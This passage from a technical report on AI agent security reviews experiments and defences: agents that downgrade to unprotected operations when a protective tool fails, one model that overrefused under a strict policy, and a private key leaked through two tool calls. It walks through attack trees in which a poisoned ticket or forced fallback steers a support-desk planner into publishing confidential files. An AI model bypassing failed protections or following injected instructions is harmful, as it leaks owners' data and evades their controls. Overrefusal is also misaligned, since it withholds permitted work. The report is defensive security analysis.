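In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether agents would stop if they understood more clearly that a protection had failed. The experiment used four models and 1,296 runs, and varied how many calls failed, how the failure was described and whether the agent could check signed evidence from the host.

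The tool's wording hardly affected how often agents downgraded. They did so in 43 of 143 runs when it reported an explicit failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result and 48 of 142 when the status was unknown. Signed evidence cut DeepSeek Flash's downgrades under unknown status from 6 in 36 to none, but did not reduce GPT-4o mini's. In 68 runs, an agent received authentic confirmation that the protection was not in place and still planned the unprotected operation. Only some of the experiment's nine conditions supplied signed evidence, so the 68 shouldn't be read as a share of all 1,296 runs.

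Some models downgraded more often when more calls failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro downgraded in 7 of 36 runs when one call failed and in 20 of 36 when three did, while Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Every downgrade followed a new response that the model produced after receiving the failure message, which rules out the possibility that the agent had already queued the unsafe call.

Letting an agent hand its task to a person seems to work better than describing the problem to it. Chen and colleagues added a tool for this, with instructions for using it. Among runs in which the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck, the share with a later unsafe request fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. The drawback was that in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

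Labels on the tools help too. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran ToolPrivBench with each tool labelled with its privilege level. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the move to a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool did more, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

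General instructions to be careful can make an already cautious model perform worse. The *AgentAbstain* tests measured the share of task pairs that models handled correctly, acting or holding back as each task required. A strict policy raised Gemini 3 Flash's share from 40.1 to 62.9 per cent but lowered Opus 4.7's from 59.1 to 51.2 per cent, because Opus began refusing tasks it should have done.

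### ARGUS and the check at the moment of effect

Ma and colleagues built a defence called ARGUS that lets the agent change its plan freely but takes the protections out of the plan. It has four parts:

1. **Obligations held outside the plan.** A trusted contract, which the system's owner writes, lists what must be true before each kind of sensitive action. An upload might need a clean scan and a valid authorisation. If the scanner fails, the authorisation still counts and the scan remains outstanding, whatever the agent decides to do next.
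2. **Evidence tied to one thing.** A scan result applies to a particular user, file path, destination and fingerprint of the file's contents. If someone edits the file, the old result no longer counts. For a backup, ARGUS looks for an exact copy of the original and doesn't rely on a record that a backup tool ran.
3. **Rehearsal in an isolated copy.** The agent can submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS tries out on copies of the files and records, checking the obligations before every step. It rejects a plan that edits a file first and copies it second. For database queries it uses an empty version of the database. A plan that passes gets a single-use identifier tied to the state of the system at that moment.
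4. **A check at the moment of effect.** Just before each real operation, ARGUS checks the obligations again against current conditions. Ordinary tool calls go through the same check, so switching to another upload tool doesn't avoid it. If something is missing, ARGUS stops the operation and tells the agent what it lacks.

The last check is needed because conditions can change after a plan passes its rehearsal. The first repair to mcp-atlassian failed for a similar reason, since the server looked up an address again after checking it. Ma and colleagues scripted 112 operations whose authority had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A version of ARGUS that didn't recheck authority let all 112 through, and the version that did rejected them all.

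### Blocking compared with guided recovery

A gate that only blocks actions can leave much legitimate work unfinished. Ma and colleagues therefore compared three arrangements in another 864 runs with four models: no defence, a gate that blocked unsafe actions with a generic message, and the same gate with trusted guidance on how to meet the missing conditions. The agents had the same tools in all three. In the runs with faults, the first three calls to the main protective service failed.

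All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without a defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs scheduled with a gate. The undefended agents often looked successful. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks under faults, but kept the protection intact in only 19 of them.

GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks under faults (25.7 per cent) with blocking alone, and safely finished 21 of 33 (63.6 per cent) with guidance. This improvement is less certain than it looks, because its confidence interval reaches zero. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 (77.8 per cent) to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little to gain because it already finished nearly every task with blocking alone.

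The rehearsal step seems to have contributed little. ARGUS accepted only 23 recovery plans in the experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them. Most of the benefit must have come from refusals that explained what was missing. A company could add such refusals to an existing gate without building the isolated copy.

A correctly placed gate should produce zero violations, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The result confirms that the gate covered every route in a small local environment with 12 kinds of task. A real workflow may have tools that aren't connected to the gate, or operations that span several systems and can't be checked and carried out as a single step. The owner also has to write the contract correctly, and the gate won't enforce an obligation that nobody thought of.

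Some conditions are also much easier to check than others. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested an automatic check on 9,930 shell commands before they ran. It caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. Checks on a command's syntax and on whether the program existed caught half of all errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from comparing the command's options with incomplete help text.

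The support desk's main obligation is easy to enforce because the upload tool can refuse any file whose fingerprint doesn't match one the scanner has cleared. This check doesn't require judging the planner's reasons for publishing the file. If the scanner is down, the planner can try another approved scanner or pass the ticket to staff.

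## Finding and scoring attack paths

A fingerprint check on the support desk's upload tool is easy to build, but someone first has to notice that an unscanned file could reach the tool. A reviewer who looks at the desk one part at a time may miss this.

### A review that passes every part

Suppose a reviewer goes through the desk with STRIDE, the six-category checklist, and considers each part in turn.

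| Part | What the reviewer asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket store | Can a stranger read or change someone else's ticket? | No, customers see only their own |
| Reader | Can a hostile ticket make it take a harmful action? | No, it has no tools |
| Planner | Can an outsider send it requests? | No, only the orchestrator can |
| MCP server | Will it give documents to the wrong caller? | No, it answers only the planner |
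| Scanner | Can anyone change its verdict? | No, it signs each one |
| Upload tool | Can an outsider publish a file? | No, it accepts requests only from the planner |
| Gateway | Will a provider's outage stop the desk? | No, it switches to a second provider |

All seven answers are correct. Now suppose a stranger opens a ticket claiming that their contract entitles them to the internal price list. The reader summarises the ticket accurately. The planner, whose job is to find what customers need, opens the list and requests an upload. The scanner finds no malware, and it finds no confidentiality label because nobody labelled the list. The upload tool then publishes it.

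Checking the connections as well as the parts might not help, because nobody altered the summary on its way to the planner and nobody else read it. The reviewer needed to ask what the planner might do with an accurate summary of a deceptive ticket. The gateway's answer is also misleading, because the second provider protects the desk against outages but also gives a stranger another model to try.

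Schneider's imagined office assistant passed its review in the same way. Schneider also gives a real example, EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking anything. The six categories are still useful if the reviewer applies them to whole paths. To find the paths, Schneider starts from an entry point, writes a concrete scenario and follows it through five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. In each zone, the reviewer asks what would happen if the controls failed.

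### An attack tree for the support desk

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that lead there. If steps are joined by OR, the attacker needs only one of them. If they are joined by AND, the attacker needs all of them, in any order. An ordered AND, often written SAND, requires all of them in the order given.

Here is a tree for the company's main concern.

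**Goal: a confidential document appears on the download page.** (Ordered AND: stages 1, 2 and 3.)

1. The attacker's instruction reaches the planner. (OR)
   - *Poisoned ticket* (ordered AND): a stranger writes the instruction in a ticket, then the reader repeats it in the summary.
   - *Connector* (ordered AND): the attacker changes a tool description on the MCP server, then the host loads it without comparing it with the approved version.
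2. The planner follows the instruction and requests an upload. (OR)
   - *Main model*: the first provider's model follows it.
   - *Forced fallback* (ordered AND): the attacker uses up the first provider's allowance, then the second provider's model follows the instruction.
3. The document gets past the scanner. (OR)
   - *Missed* (AND): nobody has labelled the document, and the scanner relies on labels.
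   - *Skipped* (ordered AND): the scanner stops responding, then the planner uploads the document unscanned.

The price list leaked along a path from the poisoned ticket through the main model to the missed label. An attacker who has compromised the connector doesn't need a ticket, because the planner reads the tool description when handling any user's request. The forced fallback starts with a ticket, like the first path, but the attacker also floods the desk so that a different model reads the summary.

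With two options at each of three stages, the tree has eight complete paths. Comparing tool descriptions with the approved versions blocks the four that use the connector. Making the upload tool reject unscanned files blocks the four that skip the scanner. Allowing it to publish only documents that staff had cleared for customers would block all eight, because every path passes through the upload tool, which security engineers would call a choke point.

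The tree misses a leak, though, because its goal mentions only the download page. The planner could copy the price list into the text of its reply, which involves neither the scanner nor the upload tool. A company that wants to keep the prices secret should state the goal more broadly, as confidential information reaching a stranger, and redraw the tree.

### Attack graphs

Each attack tree has one goal, so a team analysing several goals has to repeat the steps they share. An attack graph includes each step once and connects it to everything it makes possible. Software can generate the graph from a description of the system and recalculate it when the system changes.

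MulVAL, an open-source program for this, works from facts and rules. A fact describes the system, such as "the reader sends text to the planner". A rule describes how an attacker could advance. A simplified rule for the support desk might look like this:

```
misled(B) :- misled(A), sendsText(A, B).
```

The left side of a rule holds if everything on the right does, so an attacker who has misled component A can also mislead any component B that receives A's text. MulVAL applies the rules repeatedly until it finds nothing new.

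*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications with several agents. Its facts record which agents take user input, which tools each one has, how agents exchange data and which of them use the internet. A separate database lists known attacks on particular versions of language models. For a trip planner and an automatic email responder, the system produced graphs of multi-step attacks that ended in data theft or misinformation.

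None of the six kinds of fact in the method's application model describes a backup model or what causes a switch to it. Since the vulnerabilities depend on the model version, a team using this method should generate the graph twice, once with the usual models and once with the backups. Any path that appears only in the second graph comes from the fallback.

According to *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022), most attack graphs scale poorly to large networks, and some frameworks simplify the analysis by assuming, for example, that an attacker never loses an ability once they have gained it. This assumption could exaggerate the danger of a fallback that lasts a few minutes, because the graph would treat the backup model as available for the rest of the attack.

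### Scoring a path

Eight paths are too many to fix at once, so a team needs some way to rank them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score attack trees with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For each step, they find a published flaw that resembles it and borrow that flaw's ratings. The exploitability score, which is higher when a step is easier, is

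E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors have these standard values in CVSS version 3.1:

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
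| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A step that anyone can carry out over the internet, with no special conditions and no help from a user, scores 3.89, the highest possible.

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. They combine the scores as follows:

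1. Among alternatives, take the maximum, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
2. Among steps that are all required, take the minimum, because the hardest one limits the attacker.
3. Replace the execution step's complexity rating with the one that most of the preconditions have. A tie counts as high.
4. Take the lower of the precondition score and the adjusted execution score as the score for the whole path.
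5. Add the impact once, at the goal, and round up to one decimal place.

The impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Adding the impact only at the goal avoids counting the same harm at every step.

The paper's toy example has two alternative preconditions, one scoring 2.8 with low complexity and the other 1.6 with high complexity, so the maximum is 2.8. The complexity ratings are tied, although the paper calls the majority rating "tie-free", so the execution step gets high complexity by default. The example assumes an adjusted score of 2.1 for the execution step, and the path takes this score because it is lower than 2.8. A confidentiality loss of 0.56 gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, which is added to the path score for a total of 5.7.

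### Findings from a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied this to a design for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians using medical records. They built trees for three goals: interfering with treatment, leaking records and blocking access to records. Several weaknesses recurred across the trees, including weak authentication, which gave the attacker a way in in all three. In the tree for blocking access, all seven branches shared the same five preconditions.

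Fixing a shared weakness may not change the score, though it is an obvious place to start. In the access tree, weak authentication and unlimited requests to input interfaces both score 3.89. If a hospital fixed only the authentication, the score would stay the same because an attacker could still use the unlimited requests.

They also compared sets of defences for two of the ways to interfere with treatment. Costs run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), and a range means that the set includes controls with different cost levels.

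| Defences | Prompt injection: score | Cost | Orchestration errors: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Strengthen the main precondition or preconditions | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| Strengthen all preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Protect only the execution step | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Strengthen all preconditions and protect the execution step | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

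For orchestration errors, such as an attacker adding tasks to the workflow, protecting only the execution step scored as well as applying all the controls. For prompt injection, strengthening all the preconditions scored best, and adding human approval for high-impact actions did not improve the score further. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it helps a team avoid adding two controls for the same reduction. They still recommend human approval in case the other controls fail.

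The advice about preconditions doesn't transfer well to the support desk. In the hospital, an attacker first has to take control of the channel that carries prompts, for example by hijacking a clinician's account or computer. At the support desk, that channel is a public form that the company can't close without turning customers away, so it will get more from limiting what the planner can do.

### Testing the method

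The scores barely separate the risks, since 13 of the 15 branches across the three goals scored exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks work over a network without privileges or help from a user, and that the three goals have equal impact. They recommend using the scores to compare a path before and after a defence is added, and using the tree to find weaknesses. That is sensible, but it gives a team little guidance on which of the 13 tied branches to address first.

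The rule about complexity can make a system look safer when a reviewer finds another way into it. In the first two stages of the support desk's tree, without the scanner, the poisoned ticket has low complexity. If it is the only way in, both stages score 3.89 and the total is 7.5. The reviewer then adds the connector, which has high complexity because the attacker must first tamper with the MCP server. This creates a tie, so the execution step changes to high complexity and its score drops to 2.22. The total falls to 5.9, even though a stranger can still use the ticket as before.

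Defaulting to high complexity lowers the estimated risk, so it is lenient, although Nagaraja and Bahsi describe it as conservative. Their method would be safer if it scored each entry point separately, with its own complexity, and then used the highest score.

Forced fallbacks hardly affect the score either. CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity, so a backup model that is ten times easier to mislead than the main one could still get the same rating. If both are rated low complexity, the maximum of their scores is still 3.89.

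Taking the minimum along a path also ignores the path's length. An attack with one difficult step gets the same score as one with five equally difficult steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities accounts for length, but the result is accurate only if the steps are independent, and they often aren't when the agents run on similar models. If three agents each follow an instruction 10 per cent of the time, the product is 0.1 per cent, but the actual chance that all three follow it could be close to 10 per cent.

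If each step is scored by its probability of success, the lowest score is the most pessimistic estimate for the whole attack, since an attack can't succeed more often than its hardest step. When success at one step makes success at the next more likely, the true probability lies between the product of the scores and the lowest score. A team could calculate both and, if they differ a lot, test the whole chain with the same text.

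The maximum over alternatives is too optimistic by the same reasoning. Three independent ways in, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, give a patient attacker a 49 per cent chance that at least one works. The maximum stays at 20 per cent however many fallbacks the company adds. (CVSS exploitability scores aren't probabilities, so a path scoring 3.89 isn't 1.75 times as likely to succeed as one scoring 2.22.)

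Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude lateral movement into external systems, which is the method's main limitation for a multi-component workflow. They keep the CVSS Scope field, which records whether a flaw in one security domain affects another, at "unchanged" throughout. Under the standard CVSS formulas, setting it to "changed" would raise a typical 7.5 path to 8.6. The higher score would reflect the added danger but wouldn't show where the attacker could go next. At Cline, scoring the issue-reading job alone would have revealed little about the five million installations that Cline's release tokens could reach.

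A team can work around this by setting the goal in the other system and adding the intermediate steps to the tree. The arithmetic is the same, but the team needs to know what each credential gives access to, including in systems that other companies run, which is difficult.

### What the standard frameworks add

Several organisations publish lists that help a reviewer find missing branches. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a Top 10 for agentic applications. According to Schneider, its risks include goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. The list gives teams a common name for each step in a tree and includes suggested defences. A document published in May 2026 links each risk to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. According to the document, a link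 shows "relevance, not sufficiency", so a certified desk could still have all eight paths.

OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems adds four factors to check: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, agent identity management, and communication between agents. To check communication, a reviewer of the support desk would examine the summary that the reader passes to the planner.

MAESTRO, a framework from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying models to the wider set of agents the system deals with. Schneider uses it at the end of a review to find neglected layers. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with it to study Google's protocol for letting agents make payments. The protocol requires signed authorisations, but an attacker can influence a purchase before anyone signs it, for example through a false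 product description. The valid signature then authorises something the user didn't want.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and checked each one against five system designs. They counted a design as separate only if it exposed a threat that the others didn't. In one design, the buyer's and seller's agents share an MCP server, so an attacker who compromises the server can influence both sides of the sale. The same test would work for fallbacks. If switching to a fallback exposes a threat that the normal setup doesn't, the fallback needs its own analysis.

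To rank the threats, they used OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), version 0.5. It combines a CVSS score with ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tool use, memory and contact with other agents. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and the formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS score + sum of the ten features) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

Threat maturity was 0.97 because the attacks existed only as demonstrations, and the mitigation factor was 1 because there were no defences. Poisoning the agent's information before it signs had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a feature total of 6.5, which gives an overall score of 7.2. Reusing a valid authorisation scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, because several agents can reuse it many times at once.

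This lets the same flaw get different scores in different designs, which CVSS does not. But averaging the two parts moves the reused authorisation from a CVSS score of 8.9, near the top of the "high" band, down to "medium" in AIVSS, because the attack depends little on the agent's special abilities. An attacker who spends someone else's money does the same damage whether or not the attack relies on those abilities. By default, Aviv and colleagues also give protocol downgrades that work the same way every time no points for unpredictability or self-modification, so a reliable forced fallback could rank below a less reliable prompt injection.

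ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims. It now includes a lateral movement tactic, created on 27 October 2025, though the data file for version 2026.07 links only a handful of techniques to it (MITRE, 2026). Sources differ on whether ATLAS has this tactic, apparently because of their dates. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics for version 5.0.0, while the 2026.07 data file has 16. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* notes that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users.

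ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These grades would help the support desk decide which branches to prioritize. MITRE (2026) has mapped attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and used the diagrams to identify techniques that many of the attacks depend on.

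| Framework | What it would add for the support desk | What the company would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Names and defences for the steps in the tree | Find out how the steps connect |
| OWASP multi-agent guide | A reminder to examine what the reader tells the planner | Work out what the planner could do with it |
| MAESTRO | A check for neglected layers, such as the gateway | Trace paths between the layers |
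| MITRE ATLAS | Evidence on which techniques attackers really use | Decide which of them apply to the desk |
| OWASP AIVSS | Different scores for different designs | Judge the damage separately |

None of the ten OWASP risks, seven MAESTRO layers or 16 ATLAS tactics is specifically about fallbacks, though cascading failures come closest. A team could work through all three lists and still not know what its desk does when the first provider stops responding.

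### Making an inventory of fallbacks

A separate inventory can fill this gap. It should cover each alternative route in the workflow and record five things.

1. **The route.** Some are in the gateway's settings or in the orchestrator's code for handling errors. Others belong to a provider, such as Anthropic's switch from Fable to Opus. An agent may also improvise one, so the team should disable each protective tool in a test environment and watch what the agent does. Staff have workarounds too, and the easiest way to find those is to ask.
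2. **Who can trigger it.** The team should assume that a stranger can trigger any fallback that depends on the volume, length or wording of tickets.
3. **Which protections remain.** Filters, tool limits, scans, approvals and rules on storing data may each disappear at the switch.
4. **How long it lasts.** A fallback may cover one request, a conversation or everything until somebody resets it.
5. **How the system records it.** The record should show the cause, the ticket involved and which model or tool took over.

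The support desk's inventory might begin like this. The details are invented.

| Route | Who can trigger it | Protections that remain | How long it lasts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second provider's model runs the planner | Anyone who sends enough tickets | Tool limits and scanner, but not the first provider's filters | Until staff reset the gateway | In the gateway's log, without a ticket number |
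| A second scanner checks files | Anyone who uses up the first scanner's quota | Malware check, but no check for confidential material | Until the quota resets | In the second scanner's log |
| The planner uploads without a scan | Anyone who can make the scanner fail | None that check the file | One upload | None, and the ticket shows as solved |
| A staff member answers by hand | Anyone whose ticket the desk can't handle | The person's judgement, but their account can open more files | One ticket | In the ticket's history |

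The unscanned upload is the most urgent attack path because a stranger can cause it, nothing checks the file and nobody would find out. The second provider is next, because one burst of tickets could leave the desk on a less familiar model for days. The table also shows that the second scanner isn't a safe substitute for the first, since it doesn't check for the information the company most wants to keep private. Passing a ticket to a person can also be risky, and some attackers may prefer it because the person can open files that the planner can't.

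Each route should then become a branch in the attack tree, with its trigger as the first step. If a stranger can reliably cause the trigger, the team should score the rest of the branch as though the fallback were always on. Schneider recommends asking what happens if each defence is misconfigured, if someone bypasses it, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts. For a fallback, the team should also ask what happens if the defence is unavailable.

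An inventory goes out of date even if the company changes nothing. For example, Anthropic's recommended backups changed within months. It is worth repeating the review after any provider change, and the disabling tests whenever the planner gets a new model or tool.

### Does any method find more real flaws?

There seems to be no evidence that one of these methods finds more real flaws in AI workflows than another. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP's list of language model risks miss what happens in an agent's reasoning, and applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent instead. The argument is plausible, but it compares what the methods are meant to cover and doesn't show that reviewers using MAESTRO find problems that equally skilled reviewers using STRIDE would miss.

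The other studies have similar limits. Gandhi and colleagues attacked their two applications and generated graphs of the attacks. This shows that the software can represent such attacks, but not that it would find unfamiliar ones. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored a design and had no running system to attack.

Aviv and colleagues went further by building a test system and demonstrating attacks that covered all eight threats they had rated as high. This is good evidence that those eight are real, but without attacks on a sample of the other 40, it does not show whether the scores separate serious threats from minor ones. The team also compared their catalogue's coverage with that of a tool called STRIDE-GPT, and asked eight raters to score threats independently to measure agreement about severity. Nobody could count the flaws each method found in a live deployment, because the payment protocol had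 no public deployment at the time.

To compare the methods fairly, organisers would plant known flaws in a working support desk, including some in its connections and fallbacks. Teams of similar skill would each use a different method for the same number of hours, and the organisers would count the planted flaws each team found and the false alarms it raised. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to choose methods by the time and effort they take. STRIDE and the fallback inventory need little more than a diagram and access to the settings, so it makes sense to start with them. Attack trees take longer, so the company could limit them to the two or three outcomes it most wants to prevent.

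## Limiting how far a compromise spreads

Once the support desk's team has drawn its attack paths, it can decide where to cut them. A path usually depends on several links: untrusted text influences a decision, the decision leads to a privileged action, the compromise spreads from one component to the next, and it persists after the task that introduced it has ended. Each link needs its own defence, because a measure that cuts one may not affect the others.

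### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its origin and its permitted readers, then checks the labels before a sensitive action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual scheme. If the support desk used it against the stranger who wants the price list, it would work like this:

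1. **Label at the source.** The ticket is untrusted, and the customer and support staff may read it. The price list is trusted, but only staff may read it.
2. **Carry the labels along.** Anything made from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it. The reader's summary is therefore as untrusted as the ticket, and so is a draft that combines the summary with the price list. Only support staff may read that draft.
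3. **Check before acting.** A tool that sends data out may run if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to call it, or if every recipient may read the data. The planner acted on an untrusted summary and the public may not read the price list, so the software refuses the upload.

A patch that anyone may read would pass the same check, so the desk could still do most of its work. The check is also useful during a fallback, because its result doesn't depend on which model runs the planner. But it would not stop a misled planner from publishing the wrong patch.

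The second step is the hard one, because a model's output doesn't show which inputs influenced it. Assuming that all of them did is safe but leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block harmless work. For example, once the planner has opened the staff-only price list, a thank-you note to the customer is also labelled staff-only.

Some researchers try to estimate which inputs mattered. *Sightline* (2026) reports that it let no attack through an integrity check and removed more label creep than seven alternatives, the best of which removed 38.3 per cent. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES, an earlier system. In 40 scenarios, untrusted data affected a decision only indirectly, as when a ticket changes which file an agent picks but none of the ticket's text appears in the result. NeuroTaint caught 37 of these and FIDES caught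 17. In 140 scenarios with no influence to find, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 scenarios designed to confuse it with several sources or overlapping topics. Such estimates can make labels more usable, but the labels no longer support a guarantee because they are only probably right.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that determines the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

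1. A planning model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the result.
2. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The program stores it in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks each value's label. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the label lists the sources that affected the value and the components that may read it.
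4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary and may influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add another email to the program. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description would reach the planning model directly. At the support desk, CaMeL would protect the plan from a hostile ticket but not from a compromised connector.

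This design suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance. It doesn't suit a request such as "do everything on the list in this email", because the planning model can't read the list. Operating a computer through its screen is also difficult, since the program has to anticipate what might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for plans on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with injection attacks.

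In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on recent models. An ELBA agent writes its programs in Haskell, and a type checker rejects forbidden kinds of action before anything runs. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the agent can read untrusted data and then decide what to do next, but it loses privileges when it reads that data. The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

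| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The policies caused most of the drop in completed tasks because they also blocked legitimate actions. ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but took about three times as long to run. These figures come from one group of 21 tasks, and a company with different policies could get quite different results.

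Every model resisted all the standard attacks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't be used to measure how much the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making ELBA's sub-agents obey any injected instruction they read. Without policies, between 16 and 42 per cent of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded, but the agents completed only 40 to 48 per cent of their tasks, compared with 67 to 76 per cent without policies.

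This is a better test for a threat model than another set of injections, because it measures what the outer defence does once the model has failed. The result will also stay relevant as attacks improve.

### Asking a person less often

A blocked action doesn't have to end the task, because the system can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare such a system with products that already request approval for every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent of this kind needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels cut this to 32, and FIDES, which also hides untrusted data in variables, cut it to 19. The share of tasks finished without any approval rose from 24.3 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50.1 per cent for FIDES. It reached 59.1 per cent for Prudentia, a version that tells the agent about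 the policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. A single endorsement can replace ten approvals when an email contains ten legitimate tasks, but it also permits all ten actions if the user carelessly endorses a hostile email. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their study that a person would stop any harmful request, although they acknowledge that people who see frequent prompts start to approve them without reading.

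An approval is also of little use if the tool does more than is in its description. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file-writing tool that also logs each call and the size of what it wrote, although its description doesn't mention the logging. The paper proposes software that analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network. Small sandboxes inside the tool would then limit each effect for each call. Adam, Lu and colleagues have tried a prototype on one real MCP server.

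Adam and colleagues also saw Claude 4.5 Haiku leak a secret with two ordinary tools. It copied a configuration file containing a private key into a new project, then published the project on GitHub at the user's request. Checking either tool call alone could miss the leak. A label that stayed with the key when it was copied would have blocked the publication.

### Passing work from one agent to another

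Protecting every agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a workflow of three CaMeL agents with no additional policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outsider. An orchestrator had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to a notification agent. Neither of the first two agents changed its plan, but the notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

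The paper calls this boundary laundering. The support desk has the same weakness wherever the planner treats the reader's summary as an instruction. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data and its labels in variables that the receiving agent's planning model can't read.

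Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks per model in each arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
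| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. Every attack that got past CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering, so multi-CaMeL closed a real gap, though a small one in this test. An attacker who designed injections to cross between agents would probably have exploited this gap more often.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL in each agent lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. A team that already accepts the lower completion rate with CaMeL therefore loses little more by protecting the handoffs too.

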